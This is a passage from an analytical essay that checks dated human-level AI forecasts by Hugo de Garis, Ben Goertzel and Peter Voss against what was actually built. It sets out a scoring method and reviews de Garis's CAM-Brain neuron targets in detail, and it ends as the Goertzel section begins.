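# Dated forecasts of human-level AI by Ben Goertzel, Peter Voss and Hugo de Garis, and how they turned out

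## The three project leaders and how a dated forecast can be scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to learn and solve problems across the range that humans can. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) points out that the founders of artificial intelligence in the 1950s arguably had such a machine in mind. Most researchers later settled for programs that do one job well, such as playing chess. In the 1990s and 2000s a few people still pursued the original aim in small projects of their own, and three of them set deadlines. Hugo de Garis promised an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss promised software with general intelligence, often on condition that someone funded it. Enough of their deadlines have passed to compare what they promised with what they built.

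### De Garis, Goertzel and Voss

Hugo de Garis, born in Sydney in 1947, started out as a theoretical physicist and took a doctorate in artificial life and artificial intelligence at Brussels in 1991, according to Danaylov (2012), in *Hugo de Garis on AI*. He then spent about eight years heading the Brain Builder Group at ATR, a Japanese telecommunications research institute, and also relied on collaborators in six countries. A biography for one of his seminars at the Krasnow Institute in Virginia defines "brain building" as assembling tens of thousands of small neural circuits, each evolved in special hardware, into a brain, following an overall plan that people draw up. An American firm, Genobyte, made the hardware to his design. In 2000 he moved to Starlab, a research laboratory in Brussels. Goertzel reported at the time, in *Hugo de Garis*, that Starlab paid his salary but did not give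 the brain project the backing it needed. De Garis went on to Utah State University and then to Xiamen University in China, and retired in 2010.

Ben Goertzel is a mathematician by training. He told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he avoided a doctorate in AI because computer science departments in the 1980s were interested only in narrow AI. After university posts in the United States, New Zealand and Australia, he went into business. Goertzel (2021), in *Goertzel CV May 2021*, reports that as chief technology officer of Webmind Inc. in New York from 1997 to 2001, he managed more than 80 scientists and engineers and helped to raise $21 million. His next company, Novamente, had 15 programmers and scientists and two sales staff by his own count, and he funded it mostly with commercial work. In 2008 he launched OpenCog, an open-source project that began with parts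 of Novamente's software.

Peter Voss came from electronics and business, and was the only one of the three who had already built and sold a large company. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's admiring profile, *Peter Voss*, he moved from Germany to South Africa at 12 and worked as an electrician, then as an electronics engineer. He founded a computer company there, took it public in 1987 with a staff of 400, sold it in 1992 and moved to the United States in 1995. There he set up Adaptive A.I. Inc., or a2i2, to build a general intelligence engine; the profile lists him as its chief executive from 2002. He launched Smart Action in 2008 to sell the technology to call centres, and has since started two more companies, AGI Innovations and Aigo, to develop it further.

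Goertzel, Voss and de Garis all have chapters in Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). In the opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel loosely group de Garis with Voss because both meant to build a mind from cooperating neural networks. They class their own system, Novamente, as "integrative", meaning that it reworks ideas from several schools of AI within one framework. They rate its chances as excellent, but warn that researchers' intuitions about their own projects are "highly chancy" and that a good share of the book's contributors must be wrong about something important.

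Goertzel and de Garis grew closer over the years. Around 2000 Goertzel knew de Garis "a little". In May 2006 both spoke at the first AGI workshop, in Bethesda, and sat on a panel about the bottlenecks to AGI and how soon it would come, published as Franklin, de Garis and colleagues (2006), *Panel Discussion*. De Garis joined Novamente's advisory board that June. Later they worked together at Xiamen's Artificial Brain Lab and described its work in de Garis, Chen and Goertzel's *The China Brain Project* (2011). Because of these ties, agreement between their forecasts is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

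Sources disagree about who coined the term "AGI". The Lifeboat Foundation's profile of Voss credits him and others with coining it in 2001. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, credits Shane Legg, a former employee who suggested it around 2002 as the title for the book, and adds that a researcher named Mark Gubrud had already used it in 1997. Voss may have taken part in the later discussion.

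### What "human-level" means

Pennachin and Goertzel define AGI as software that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains and that controls itself, with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. There is no agreed test for whether a program has worries, so only the first half of this definition is much use for scoring forecasts. Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction* to a later collection instead requires the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas.

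"Human-level" adds the requirement that a machine perform about as well as an adult. Adams and colleagues, including Goertzel, took a practical version of this standard from Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders. Nilsson thought human-level AI would imply that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay, and he wanted systems that learn those jobs as a person would, without a special program for each. Adams and colleagues used the stages of child development, from infancy to adult reasoning, as milestones toward human-level AI. A machine with a toddler's abilities would reach one of these milestones but still be far from human-level.

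Whether a forecast of human-level AI came true can depend on how the term is defined. Suppose someone had predicted human-level AI by the end of 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, in March of that year. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last revised in February 2026, quotes OpenAI's description of the model as performing at a human level on various professional and academic benchmarks but being less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios. The forecast was right if "human-level" means passing examinations, but plainly wrong if it means doing Nilsson's paid jobs.

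Wang, who co-edited two books with Goertzel, concludes from the lack of consensus that claims that AGI has arrived, or will arrive in a certain year, are "only personal opinions". That seems too strong, because a forecaster can be held to the definition he gave even if other researchers don't share it. Where he gave none, the adult standard is a fair default. A project leader who promises that his team will build something is not proved right if a different company builds it by other means.

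### Components, capabilities and events

Forecasts about artificial minds tend to mix different kinds of claims. The simplest is a component count, such as a billion artificial neurons. Anyone with access to the machine can check the count, but it is almost no guide to what the machine can do. De Garis knew this, and while he was planning a robot kitten with a billion neurons, he told Goertzel that "real AI" was "still many decades away", because nobody had a clue how the brain stores a memory or what an idea is. His billion neurons were not a forecast of human-level AI, and finishing a billion-neuron machine should not be counted as a step of known size towards a mind.

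A capability claim is about behaviour, such as an agent doing what a toddler can do. This is closer to what people want to know, but harder to check. Wang warns that researchers who announce that a system "possesses capability X" have often demonstrated one instance of X, not proficiency across most cases. For example, a virtual toddler shown fetching a ball on video may not be able to fetch anything else.

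Other forecasts are about events in the world. The best known is the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than people improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer foresee or follow what comes next. De Garis forecast a war late in this century over whether to build "artilects", his word for godlike artificial intellects. No project can bring about such an event by itself, so a forecaster could be right about his machine and still be wrong about the Singularity. The event also depends on governments, rivals, the economy and whether greater intelligence speeds up further gains in intelligence, as the theory supposes.

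### Five items and five verdicts

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) is the closest model for scoring such forecasts. They worked from 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a timeline. Their first rule was to reduce each prediction to a claim that could be checked, without weakening claims they liked or inflating ones they disliked. They found that 21 of 62 expert predictions put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. A forecaster who predicts that far ahead gets no feedback for most of a career, so forecasts with nearer deadlines are worth more study, even when they fail.

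Judging a dated forecast requires five items: what the forecaster promised, when he said it, the target date, any condition he attached, and the outcome. The date of the statement can be hard to establish. Contributors to the AGI book, for example, could have written "within ten years" at any time from 2001, when by Wang's account the editors began collecting chapters, until shortly before it came out in late 2006. For target dates, Armstrong and Sotala replaced every range with its midpoint, rounded down. That works for comparing forecasts, but it would be too strict as a deadline, because a forecaster who says "2008 to 2010" should have until the end of 2010. They also treated a date for partial AI as a date for human-level AI when a forecaster gave no other. This did little harm in a plot of 95 forecasts, but with only three forecasters it would hide the difference between predicting AI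 with a toddler's abilities and predicting AI with an adult's.

The possible verdicts are these:

- Met: the promised thing existed by the end of the target date and did what the forecaster had said it would do.
- Partly met: a distinct and substantial part of it existed by then.
- Missed: the condition, if there was one, held, and the thing did not exist. Late delivery is still a miss, though a mild one if the delay was short.
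- Condition not fulfilled: the forecaster had made the promise depend on something that did not happen.
- Too vague to score: the promise, the date or the condition leaves so much room that no outcome could settle the matter.

### "Ten years, if funded"

If a forecast is conditional on funding and the funding never comes, events can neither confirm nor refute the forecast. By convention in formal logic, "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false, but a forecaster deserves no credit on that ground, because even an absurd forecast would earn the same credit if its condition were never met.

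Armstrong and Sotala class forecasts like this as plans, meaning predictions that whoever carries out a given scheme will reach a given goal. They also note that each caveat makes a prediction more likely to be true but less informative about the future. Some conditions remove the information altogether. A forecaster who says "if funded" without naming a sum can attribute any failure to a lack of money. Goertzel titled a 2014 collection of essays *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*, a condition that would be hard for an observer to verify.

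Goertzel told Muehlhauser that a main goal of his early efforts to build an AGI community was to attract money and volunteers to his own projects. A forecast of the form "ten years if funded" is partly a pitch to investors, so the forecaster has a reason to give a short timeline. The forecast may still be sincere and correct.

A forecast that depended on funding can still be partly checked if the money never came. The forecaster may have named intermediate milestones that needed little money. He may also have estimated the effort in person-years (one person working for one year), and if his team has since put in more than that without the promised result, the estimate was too low regardless of who paid for the work. Armstrong and Sotala give a reason to expect low estimates, which is that people predict labour fairly well but new insights badly. A figure in person-years assumes that only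 labour remains. They add that managers are often good at judging how long a project will take if they are not directly involved in it, but de Garis, Goertzel and Voss were each forecasting their own projects.

A scorer can also examine any period when a project did have money. Webmind's $21 million is the obvious case, but headcount can mislead. Webmind's staff also built a market predictor and a text classifier for sale, so fifteen people employed for a year did less than 15 person-years of work on AGI. Novamente probably spent an even smaller share of its staff time on AGI research. Its team took on more than 20 consulting contracts, including search tools for US Army intelligence and virtual dogs for a games company. Of the grants in Goertzel's CV that began before 2010, he describes only two as being for AGI research: $100,000 from the Jeffrey Epstein Foundation in 2001, and one of unstated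 size from a company called Enhanced Education in 2008.

### An invented forecast, scored

Suppose a researcher with a team of ten makes this forecast in 2003. If her team gets $2 million a year for five years from 2004, it will have a household robot that can learn ten chores from demonstration after the first funded year. Some time between 2008 and 2010, the robot will learn new chores as readily as a three-year-old. The Singularity should follow soon after.

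Suppose an investor gives a robot project $2 million for 2004 and then pulls out. At the end of that year, the robot can learn six chores. Four members of the team continue without pay, and by the end of 2010 the robot can learn twenty, but only in the kitchen where they trained it. The project leader has made three forecasts, and each gets its own verdict.

| | The robot | The first-year milestone | The Singularity |
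|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Learns chores as readily as a three-year-old | Learns ten chores from demonstration | Self-improving machines outrun human foresight |
| When said | 2003 | 2003 | 2003 |
| Target date | 2008–2010 | End of 2004 | "Not long" after |
| Condition | $2 million a year for five years | The first $2 million | Success with the robot, apparently |
| Outcome | One year's money; twenty chores, one kitchen | Money paid; six chores | Nothing to check |
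| Verdict | Condition not fulfilled | Partly met | Too vague to score |

Her plan implied 50 person-years of work, ten people for five years. By the end of 2010 the team had put in 34, ten in the funded year and four in each of the six years after it, so her estimate of effort is still untested. If the four had continued for another five years with no better robot, the total would have reached 54, and her estimate would have been wrong even though the investor had let her down. She could fairly answer that four people over eleven years are not equivalent to ten people over five, since volunteers get tired and equipment ages. That would be a reason to be lenient about a small overrun, but it would not help her much at 150 person-years. If the investor had paid for all five years and the robot had still been limited to its one kitchen in 2010, she would not have had this defense, and her forecast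 would have been wrong.

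## De Garis's artificial brains: a billion neurons by 2001, and what followed

For his doctorate, de Garis gave a simulated four-legged animal called Lizzy a nervous system of small neural networks. One network made it walk straight, others made it turn, peck at food or mate, and detector networks responded to prey, predators and mates. He evolved each network by trial and selection instead of designing it. In *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996), he recalled that nearly every network he tried worked. But each new one slowed the animal on his Macintosh's screen. In *An artificial brain*, De Garis and Korkin (2001) put the practical limit at about a dozen networks.

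De Garis wanted a robot kitten with a thousand behaviours. In 1993 he began the CAM-Brain project at ATR to speed up the evolution of neural networks by running it in hardware. The project was to end in 2001 with an artificial brain of a billion neurons.

### How CAM-Brain grew a neural circuit

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change state together at each tick of a clock. A cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its neighbours. De Garis and Korkin compare the grid to a chessboard with coloured squares. One rule might turn an orange square brown if the square above it is red, the one to its right yellow, the one below it blue and the one to its left green. With enough rules, patterns can travel across the grid, branch and collide. De Garis wrote rules that made the patterns behave like nerve fibres.

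In his first version, a circuit began as a short trail three cells wide. Growth instructions travelled down the middle of the trail, and each one that reached the end made the trail extend, turn or split. Where an axon (a fibre carrying signals out of a neuron) met a dendrite (a fibre carrying signals in), they formed a synapse. Once growth had finished, the same trails carried signals. Signals weakened as they travelled from the synapse to the receiving neuron, so distance replaced the numerical weights of an ordinary neural network.

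The rules stayed fixed, and a genetic algorithm evolved the sequence of growth instructions. It started with a population of random sequences, grew a circuit from each one and fed in test signals. It scored each circuit by how closely its output matched a target chosen by an engineer. It then discarded the low-scoring sequences and copied the high-scoring ones with small random changes. After dozens or hundreds of rounds, the best circuit often did roughly what the engineer wanted, though nobody could explain how it worked. De Garis accepted this because he thought brains were too complicated to design, and his method only required that the scores keep rising.

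The number of rules became a problem. The two-dimensional version needed 11,000, all written by hand. By April 1996 the three-dimensional version had more than 160,000, or nearly four million once every rule had been rotated to cover the 24 orientations of a cube. No chip of the time could hold so many. ATR's group replaced this version with a much simpler one called CoDi, short for "collect and distribute". *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000), written in December 1998, describes CoDi.

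In CoDi, each cell is a neuron, a piece of axon, a piece of dendrite or blank, and the cells contain growth instructions from the start. A neuron has five inputs, each of which adds to or subtracts from a small counter. When the counter passes a threshold, the neuron fires a one-bit signal. Each circuit, or module, fills a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells, 13,824 in all.

A stream of ones and zeros is hard to compare with a smooth target, such as the changing angle of a leg, so the group turned the stream into a curve before scoring it. In their simplified example, every 1 in the stream starts a fresh copy of the series 1, 4, 9, 5, −2, and overlapping copies add up. A stream that begins 1, 1, 0, 1 gives 1, then 4 + 1 = 5, then 9 + 4 = 13, then 5 + 9 + 1 = 15. A second procedure turned smooth curves into bits, so that engineers could think in curves throughout.

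### The CAM-Brain Machine

ATR already had a CAM-8, a computer MIT had designed to run cellular automata. Evolving one CoDi module on it took up to 69 minutes, so a brain with 10,000 modules would have taken about 500 days of continuous running. In September 1996 de Garis began discussing a faster machine with the engineer Michael Korkin, who later founded Genobyte in Boulder, Colorado. They signed a contract on Christmas Eve. The full machine was due by the end of 1997, according to the project notice copied in *FYI:COMP:de Garis* (Leitl, 1997).

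The result was the CAM-Brain Machine, or CBM. It used 72 field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure by loading new settings. They updated all 13,824 cells of a module at once, up to 11 million times a second, which made the machine 570 to 750 times as fast as the CAM-8. De Garis, De Penning and colleagues (2001) reported in *Early experiments on the CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* that a complete run of the genetic algorithm, with 100 circuits and 100 generations, took a few seconds.

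The machine's second job, after evolving modules, was to run a brain made from them. People de Garis called brain architects would decide which modules the brain needed and specify which outputs fed which inputs, with up to 180 inputs per module. The machine would store the modules in ordinary memory and run them one at a time, loading each into the chips, feeding it the signals saved from other modules, running it briefly and saving its outputs.

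The chips held only one module at a time, so a bigger brain ran more slowly. De Garis and colleagues calculated that in a brain of 32,768 modules, the most the 1998 design allowed, each cell would advance about 288 ticks a second. In the same text, they estimated that controlling a robot in real time would take 50 to 100 ticks per module, 10 to 20 times a second, or at least 500 ticks a second. By these figures, a brain with 10,000 modules would have been fast enough, but a full one would not. A billion-neuron brain on the same machine would have run at about 11 ticks a second.

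### Counting to a billion

The 1996 paper is de Garis's fullest argument for his target, and nearly all of it concerns speed. On a Sun workstation, growing and testing one network of four neurons took 6.6 minutes, so evolving it with a population of 10 over 100 generations would take 4.6 days. He estimated that a CAM-8 could do the same job in under a minute, and that ten CAM-8s could evolve a thousand neurons in 3.5 hours and a million in about five months. He then assumed that electronics would double in both speed and density every two years, giving a 16-fold gain in each over eight years, or 256-fold together. That would cut the time needed to evolve a million neurons to 13.6 hours, and a billion to 19 months. With 100 machines instead of ten, a billion would take about two months.

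The multiplication is correct, but in December 1995, when he wrote, he had six years left, not eight. Six years of doubling at that rate gives an eight-fold gain in each, or 64-fold together, so all the later times should be four times as long. A billion neurons would have taken more than six years on ten machines, or about seven months on a hundred. He did say his times were lower bounds, since they left out human thinking time and the need to evolve a brain in stages.

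De Garis's figures for the size of the machine were also inconsistent. He promised a billion neurons in a space of a trillion cells, but his timing estimates assumed about 40 neurons per million cells, which gives only 40 million neurons in a trillion cells. His own table of evolution times lists 25 trillion cells for a billion neurons.

De Garis also published running totals of neurons. An early note, *A 50,000 Neuron Artificial Brain*, gave 50,000 as the number he could grow in the CAM-8 on his desk, and called a billion by 2001 "quite feasible" because memory was cheap. The 1996 paper describes posters of 25,000 and then 100,000 neurons, and refers to "today's 100,000-neuron artificial brain". To make the first poster, he placed a single starter cell in the CAM-8's memory and let it fill the space with copies of a neuron, ready to grow connections. In the second, the neurons had grown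 their fibres. That poster showed how many neurons fitted in the memory, but they had no task as a group, and no genetic algorithm had selected them as a whole.

In April 1996 de Garis expected to reach a million neurons within a year. By November he was claiming ten million on his website and saying the project was on time, according to a copy of the statement that Broderick (1996) sent to a mailing list in *de Garis brain project*. He repeated both claims the following year in a talk abstract, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*. Neither statement explains the hundredfold jump since April. Each neuron may have used fewer cells. In the later CoDi design one neuron needed only 12 cells, and at that density the 128 million cells of memory behind the April poster would hold about 11 million neurons.

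Broderick (1997), in *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, checked the website again in December 1997 and found the same figure of ten million, still on schedule. By then de Garis had added a forecast that his brains would grow tenfold every two years, to a million modules in 2001–2002 and ten million in 2003–2005. At the roughly 100 neurons per module given in the same statement, a million modules would contain only 100 million neurons. The brains would not reach a billion neurons until 2003–2005, and only if 2,000 engineers were working on them.

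A year later he openly lowered the figure. In the December 1998 text, he gave a maximum of 40 million neurons for the brain due in 1999, but insisted that a billion was "still reachable if we really want". An abstract for a 1999 talk at the Krasnow Institute calls the billion the "original aim". The 40 million is rounded from 37,748,736 (32,768 modules × 1,152 neurons). By 2000 the machine could hold about twice as many modules, up to 65,000 according to *The CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)* (De Garis and Korkin, 2000). That makes 74.9 million neurons (65,000 × 1,152), which the later papers give as 75 million.

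| Date of claim | Neurons | Share of a billion | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1996 | 100,000 | 0.01% | Neurons grown to fill the CAM-8's memory |
| November 1996 to December 1997 | 10 million | 1% | Unexplained; perhaps smaller neurons in the same memory |
| December 1998 | 37.7 million, rounded to 40 million | 3.8% | Most that 32,768 stored modules could contain |
| 2000–2001 | 75 million | 7.5% | Most that about 65,000 stored modules could contain |

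A module could hold at most 1,152 neurons, because it had 13,824 cells and CoDi allowed only one neuron in every block of 12. De Garis and colleagues describe a typical module as having "several hundred" neurons, so a brain that used every module slot might have contained half the advertised total or less.

McLennan (1999), in *Building Artificial Brains*, a student paper for a class taught by Douglas Hofstadter, judged the group "not far behind" its timetable even at 40 million neurons. That was generous, since 40 million was 4% of the target and less than three years remained. But de Garis was right that anyone with enough money could reach a billion neurons, as long as the supply of chips lasted. Around 2000 a CBM cost $400,000, by Goertzel's account, so 27 machines of the 1998 design would have held a billion neurons for about $11 million. The manufacturer had already stopped making the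 chips, however, and Genobyte built four machines in all. Somebody would also have had to evolve nearly 900,000 modules and work out what each one was for.

### What single modules learned to do

The earliest evolved circuits came from the two-dimensional version. One grew as many synapses as it could, another produced a constant signal, and a third, which took a full day to evolve, produced a wave of a chosen frequency and height. The most interesting was a simple retina of 16 neurons that detected the speed and direction of a moving line.

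De Garis and colleagues tested CoDi modules in software while they waited for the CBM. They began with "exclusive or", a function whose output is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. After about 20 generations, the best module gave 240 correct bits out of 256, and most of its errors came from the time signals took to cross the cube. Another module worked perfectly as a timer after about 150 generations, staying silent for 30 ticks, firing for 20 and falling silent for 20 more. On a harder pattern of five alternating blocks of silence and firing over 110 ticks, the best module scored 95.7% on a scale that gave the early blocks more weight.

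They also evolved detectors. One module received a wave of three ones and three zeros, then a wave of five ones and five zeros, and over 90 ticks it fired 48 more times for the first than for the second. Another received a 12 by 12 grid of inputs and fired about 35 more times for a line moving down the grid than for 12 dots placed at random on each tick. De Garis and colleagues compared this second detector to the cells in a cat's visual system that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel won a Nobel Prize for studying, and they called it "quite an achievement".

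The test did not fully support the comparison with the cells that Hubel and Wiesel found, which respond to lines at a particular angle and speed. This module only had to distinguish a line from scattered dots, and could have done so by reacting to 12 active inputs in a row, whether or not they moved. De Garis and colleagues did not try it on a line moving upwards or at another speed. The wave detector had the same weakness, since they had given it only one wrong pattern to reject. They knew that a useful detector must reject everything except its own pattern, and they proposed testing future modules on several right and wrong patterns in a single run.

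Duration was a harder limit with the smooth curves. De Garis and Korkin found that a module followed a random target curve fairly well "only for a limited amount of time" and then drifted away from it. A kitten's movements last longer than that, so De Garis and Korkin proposed dividing a movement into slices, with a separate module for each. Part of the enormous number of modules would therefore have been used to make a single behaviour last long enough.

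In 2001, De Garis, De Penning and colleagues published the first results from the actual CBM. These also concerned single modules. They wrote that modules had to evolve well enough before anyone could build a brain from many of them. The evidence up to the deadline is therefore for individual circuits of up to about a thousand neurons. Counting only neurons that had evolved to do a job, the largest demonstrated unit was about a millionth of the size of the promised brain.

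### Why good modules did not add up to a brain

Lizzy is the best evidence for de Garis's approach. It had a working nervous system of about a dozen separately evolved modules, in which detectors triggered decisions, which triggered movements. He reasoned that if a dozen modules could cooperate, thousands could, given a fast enough machine. He planned to build up gradually from tens of modules to hundreds, then thousands.

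But the genetic algorithm needed a way to score each candidate module, so an engineer had to specify what the module should output for given inputs. This is easy for a timer, but specifying module 3,102 of a kitten's brain requires a plan of the whole brain that includes what that module contributes, and the CBM could not help with the plan. Goertzel, who otherwise admired the machine, thought this was its main limitation. He pointed out that learning to interact with other minds isn't a matter of producing the one right output for each input.

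In theory, de Garis could have evolved the whole brain, including the wiring between modules. In 1996 he was undecided about whether to evolve one module, freeze it and add the next, or to evolve several together. He preferred to build the tool first and find out by playing with it. But scoring a whole brain takes far longer than scoring a module. He told Bashor (1999), in *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*, that he would count the project a success if the kitten could amuse an average person for half an hour. Using that test, a genetic algorithm with 100 brains and 100 generations would need 10,000 half-hours, or about 208 days of continuous play. A shorter test in simulation would save time, but its score would be only a proxy for what he wanted.

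Modules that evolve separately can also fail when joined. During evolution a module gets clean test signals, but inside a brain it gets the late and imperfect outputs of other modules. De Garis and colleagues expected chains 20 or 30 modules deep and worried that the delays would add up until the kitten reacted seconds late. Errors can build up too. When the assembled system malfunctions, engineers cannot repair a module directly, because nobody knows how it works. They can only guess which module is causing the problem, write a new target and evolve a replacement.

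Against this background, the group's estimate of the labour looks very low. In 1998 they allowed half an hour of human thought for each module, covering its purpose, test signals and connections, so four engineers could design a 32,000-module brain in two years, or eight person-years. De Garis and Korkin later wanted 16 people for two years, or 32 person-years, for a 64,000-module brain. Neither estimate includes time for dealing with modules that fail to evolve, or for finding out why a hundred good ones do not work together.

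Shortly after leaving ATR in February 2000, de Garis (2000) wrote in an e-mail headed *Re: (fwd)Hugo de Garis* that combining 64,000 modules was now his biggest challenge. He had no experience yet of putting many together, because the CBM had only just started working.

### The kitten, ATR and Starlab

The brain needed a body that would make its abilities obvious to non-scientists. De Garis chose a life-size robot kitten called Robokoneko, partly because a cute robot would attract the media and help to win funding after 2001. The design was about 25 centimetres long, with 23 motors, a camera, microphones and a radio link to the CBM. The group intended to evolve its movements in commercial simulation software, since testing thousands of gaits on a real robot would have been "hopelessly slow". They admitted that this went against the whole idea of evolving at hardware speed.

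Robokoneko's completion date kept moving. In the 1997 abstract, de Garis expected to finish the robot and the plan of a 10,000-module brain by the end of that year, then evolve and install the modules in 1998. By December 1997 the robot was due in April 1999. In January 1999 Bashor reported that it should be running about "within a couple of years". In an article written after the move to Starlab, de Garis and Korkin again gave it about two years, which means 2002 or early 2003. There appears to be no published account of a finished Robokoneko moving under the control of evolved modules.

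The machine was also late. Genobyte completed the CBM and its software in 1999, and research with it began that December, two years after the date in the contract notice. Goertzel reports that the Guinness Book of World Records listed the CBM as the world's largest artificial brain. If so, the record was for capacity, since the brain itself still had to be evolved and assembled.

Wikipedia's biography of de Garis describes how the project ended: ATR's Human Information Processing laboratories closed in February 2001, Starlab went bankrupt the same year, and de Garis published his last CAM-Brain paper in 2002. The biography quotes a notice on the laboratories' own website that dates the closure to 28 February 2001, but it cites no source for the bankruptcy. For the last paper it cites De Garis and Korkin (2002), in *The CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)*, which confirms that they published a paper that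 year but not that it was the last. The title of that paper says that the machine "updates a 75 million neuron artificial brain", which a reader could easily take to mean that such a brain existed. The 2001 paper on the first hardware experiments is better evidence of what had been done, and it describes multi-module brains as still to come.

The closures do not excuse the missed target. De Garis had not made the billion-neuron target conditional on funding, his group had always expected its ATR project to end in 2001, and he had left a year before the laboratories closed. The closures do help explain why the work stopped at single modules. The CBM came into regular use only two months before he changed laboratories, and Starlab, as Goertzel noted, never funded brain building properly.

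### Ten billion neurons by 2007, and the brains planned in Utah and China

De Garis announced bigger brains before he had built the first. In an article for Times Higher Education, published around the time he moved to Starlab, he mentioned plans for a second machine, CBM-2, to handle a billion neurons. In January 2000 the Melbourne newspaper *The Age* gave a much more ambitious timetable. A brain with 75 million neurons would be finished in 2001 and go into the kitten. A second generation with more than 10 billion neurons could follow in about 2007, and a third with 1,000 billion in about 2011. This timetable survives in a mailing-list copy by Colvin (2000), in *AI*.

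The newspaper added that the 2007 brain would be at about the level of a "village idiot", with close to the 23 billion neurons it gave for a man's cortex. The article does not present this as de Garis's own wording. This is the closest any of these forecasts comes to a date for human-level AI, and it relies on neuron count as a measure of intelligence.

At about the same time, however, he told Goertzel that humanity would have to wait until it could scan the brain and analyse the results on massively parallel computers. Scanning was "probably a decade or two away", he said, and circuits would reach molecular scale in 20 years. Only then would people "be able to tackle real AI". On this account, serious work could begin in about 2020. The kitten due in 2001 was only meant to entertain and to show that brain building was possible.

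From 2001 to 2006 de Garis was at Utah State University, where his plans became smaller. *MULTI-MOD* (de Garis and Batty, 2004) presented software for running a brain of 10,000 evolved modules on an ordinary PC instead of special hardware. He had planned more than six times as many modules for the CBM.

He then moved to China, where he held posts at Wuhan and Xiamen. In 2008 he received a grant for what he called China's first artificial brain. According to Wikipedia's biography, the grant was 3 million yuan (about $436,000) and the work took place in a Brain Builder Group at Wuhan University. In the group's October 2008 progress report, however, de Garis and colleagues place the project at Xiamen University, with a total budget of 10.5 million yuan (about $1.5 million at the same exchange rate). They describe a team of about 20, including eight professors. By the end of 2011 they planned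 to have a brain of 10,000 to 50,000 modules that controlled hundreds of behaviours in a two-legged robot and made a casual observer feel that it "has a brain behind it".

Modules were now ordinary neural networks with a limited number of connections, because the team wanted to feed in camera images of up to 10,800 values each. The robot was a NAO, which the French company Aldebaran sold for about $20,000. The team decided to control the robot's 25 motors with the manufacturer's software, so the hundreds of behaviours would no longer come from evolved modules. Evolution would mainly supply pattern detectors, perhaps thousands of them.

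After six months the team had results for single detectors. They photographed six people from five angles each, and evolved a network to respond to three photographs of one person and not to photographs of two other people. The network also recognised photographs of that person it had not seen before. The team evolved detectors for shoes and mobile phones similarly. When they showed a shoe detector a face, it correctly gave a negative answer about 95% of the time.

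That error rate is respectable for one detector but would cause trouble in a brain with thousands. If a thousand detectors for other objects each had the same error rate, one face would set off about 50 of them as well as the face detector. The brain would then need a way to choose between 51 answers, which evolving each detector separately does not provide. The ATR group had foreseen this problem in 1998. To recognise handwritten letters, they would need a circuit to pick out the strongest response, and they warned that building one from CoDi modules "might not be trivial".

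In October 2008 the first "micro-brain", with about a dozen modules, was still at least a month away. Brains of 10, 20, 50 and 100 modules were to follow in the second year. The team showed that a PC could run tens of thousands of modules in real time, but these were dummies with meaningless weights. As at ATR, they had established the capacity before they had working modules to fill it. De Garis retired in late 2010, a year before the deadline. In their 2011 chapter on the project, de Garis and colleagues still described it as an effort to build the brain, and no report of a finished one seems to have followed.

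### Verdicts on the dated claims

| Claim | When said | Target date | What existed by then | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CAM-Brain Machine delivered | December 1996 | End of 1997 | A design; research use began in December 1999 | Missed by about two years |
| Robot kitten with a 10,000-module brain | 1997 | End of 1998 | A design | Missed |
| Brain with up to 40 million neurons | December 1998 | End of 1999 | A machine just coming into use | Missed |
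| Brain with a billion neurons | 1993, repeated until 1997 | End of 2001 | Memory for 75 million; single modules | Missed |
| Brain with 75 million neurons, in the kitten | January 2000 | End of 2001 | Memory for 75 million; single modules | Missed |
| A million modules, then ten million | December 1997 | End of 2002, end of 2005 | Never had the 200 and then 2,000 engineers required | Condition not fulfilled |
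| Brain with over 10 billion neurons | January 2000 | About 2007 | Plans for a smaller brain | Missed |
| Brain with 1,000 billion neurons | January 2000 | About 2011 | No known brain of any comparable size | Missed |
| Xiamen brain with 10,000–50,000 modules | October 2008 | End of 2011 | Single detectors; no known report of a finished brain | Missed, on the published record |
| Trillion-dollar industry in brain-like computers | 1996 | About 2016 | Depends on what counts as "brain-like" | Too vague to score |
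| Brain scanning good enough to start on real AI | About 2000 | 2010–2020 | Depends on how detailed the scan must be | Too vague to score |

The billion-neuron brain is the only forecast whose verdict a sympathetic judge might soften to "partly met". De Garis did get a novel machine built, the CBM, and it evolved circuits about as fast as he had said it would. But he had promised a brain, and the CBM was only the tool for making one. Even on neuron capacity alone, the forecast fell short, since four machines with room for 75 million neurons each could hold only 300 million in total.

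The Xiamen verdict is less certain because it is based on the absence of any report of success rather than a published admission of failure. Some of the robot's planned behaviours may well have worked, but the manufacturer's software controlled the motors, so that would not have shown that the evolved brain worked.

The dates for two of his predictions have not yet arrived. In 2008 he expected artificial brains for home robots to be the world's biggest industry by about 2030. He also predicted a war over artilects late in this century.

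## Goertzel's Webmind and Novamente forecasts, 2001–2009

Goertzel usually promised a thinking program on the condition that someone fund the work, unlike de Garis, who promised a billion neurons without that condition. Goertzel published his most detailed timetable in April 2001, just after the company he had founded to write the program closed.

### Webmind's three years of nearly finishing

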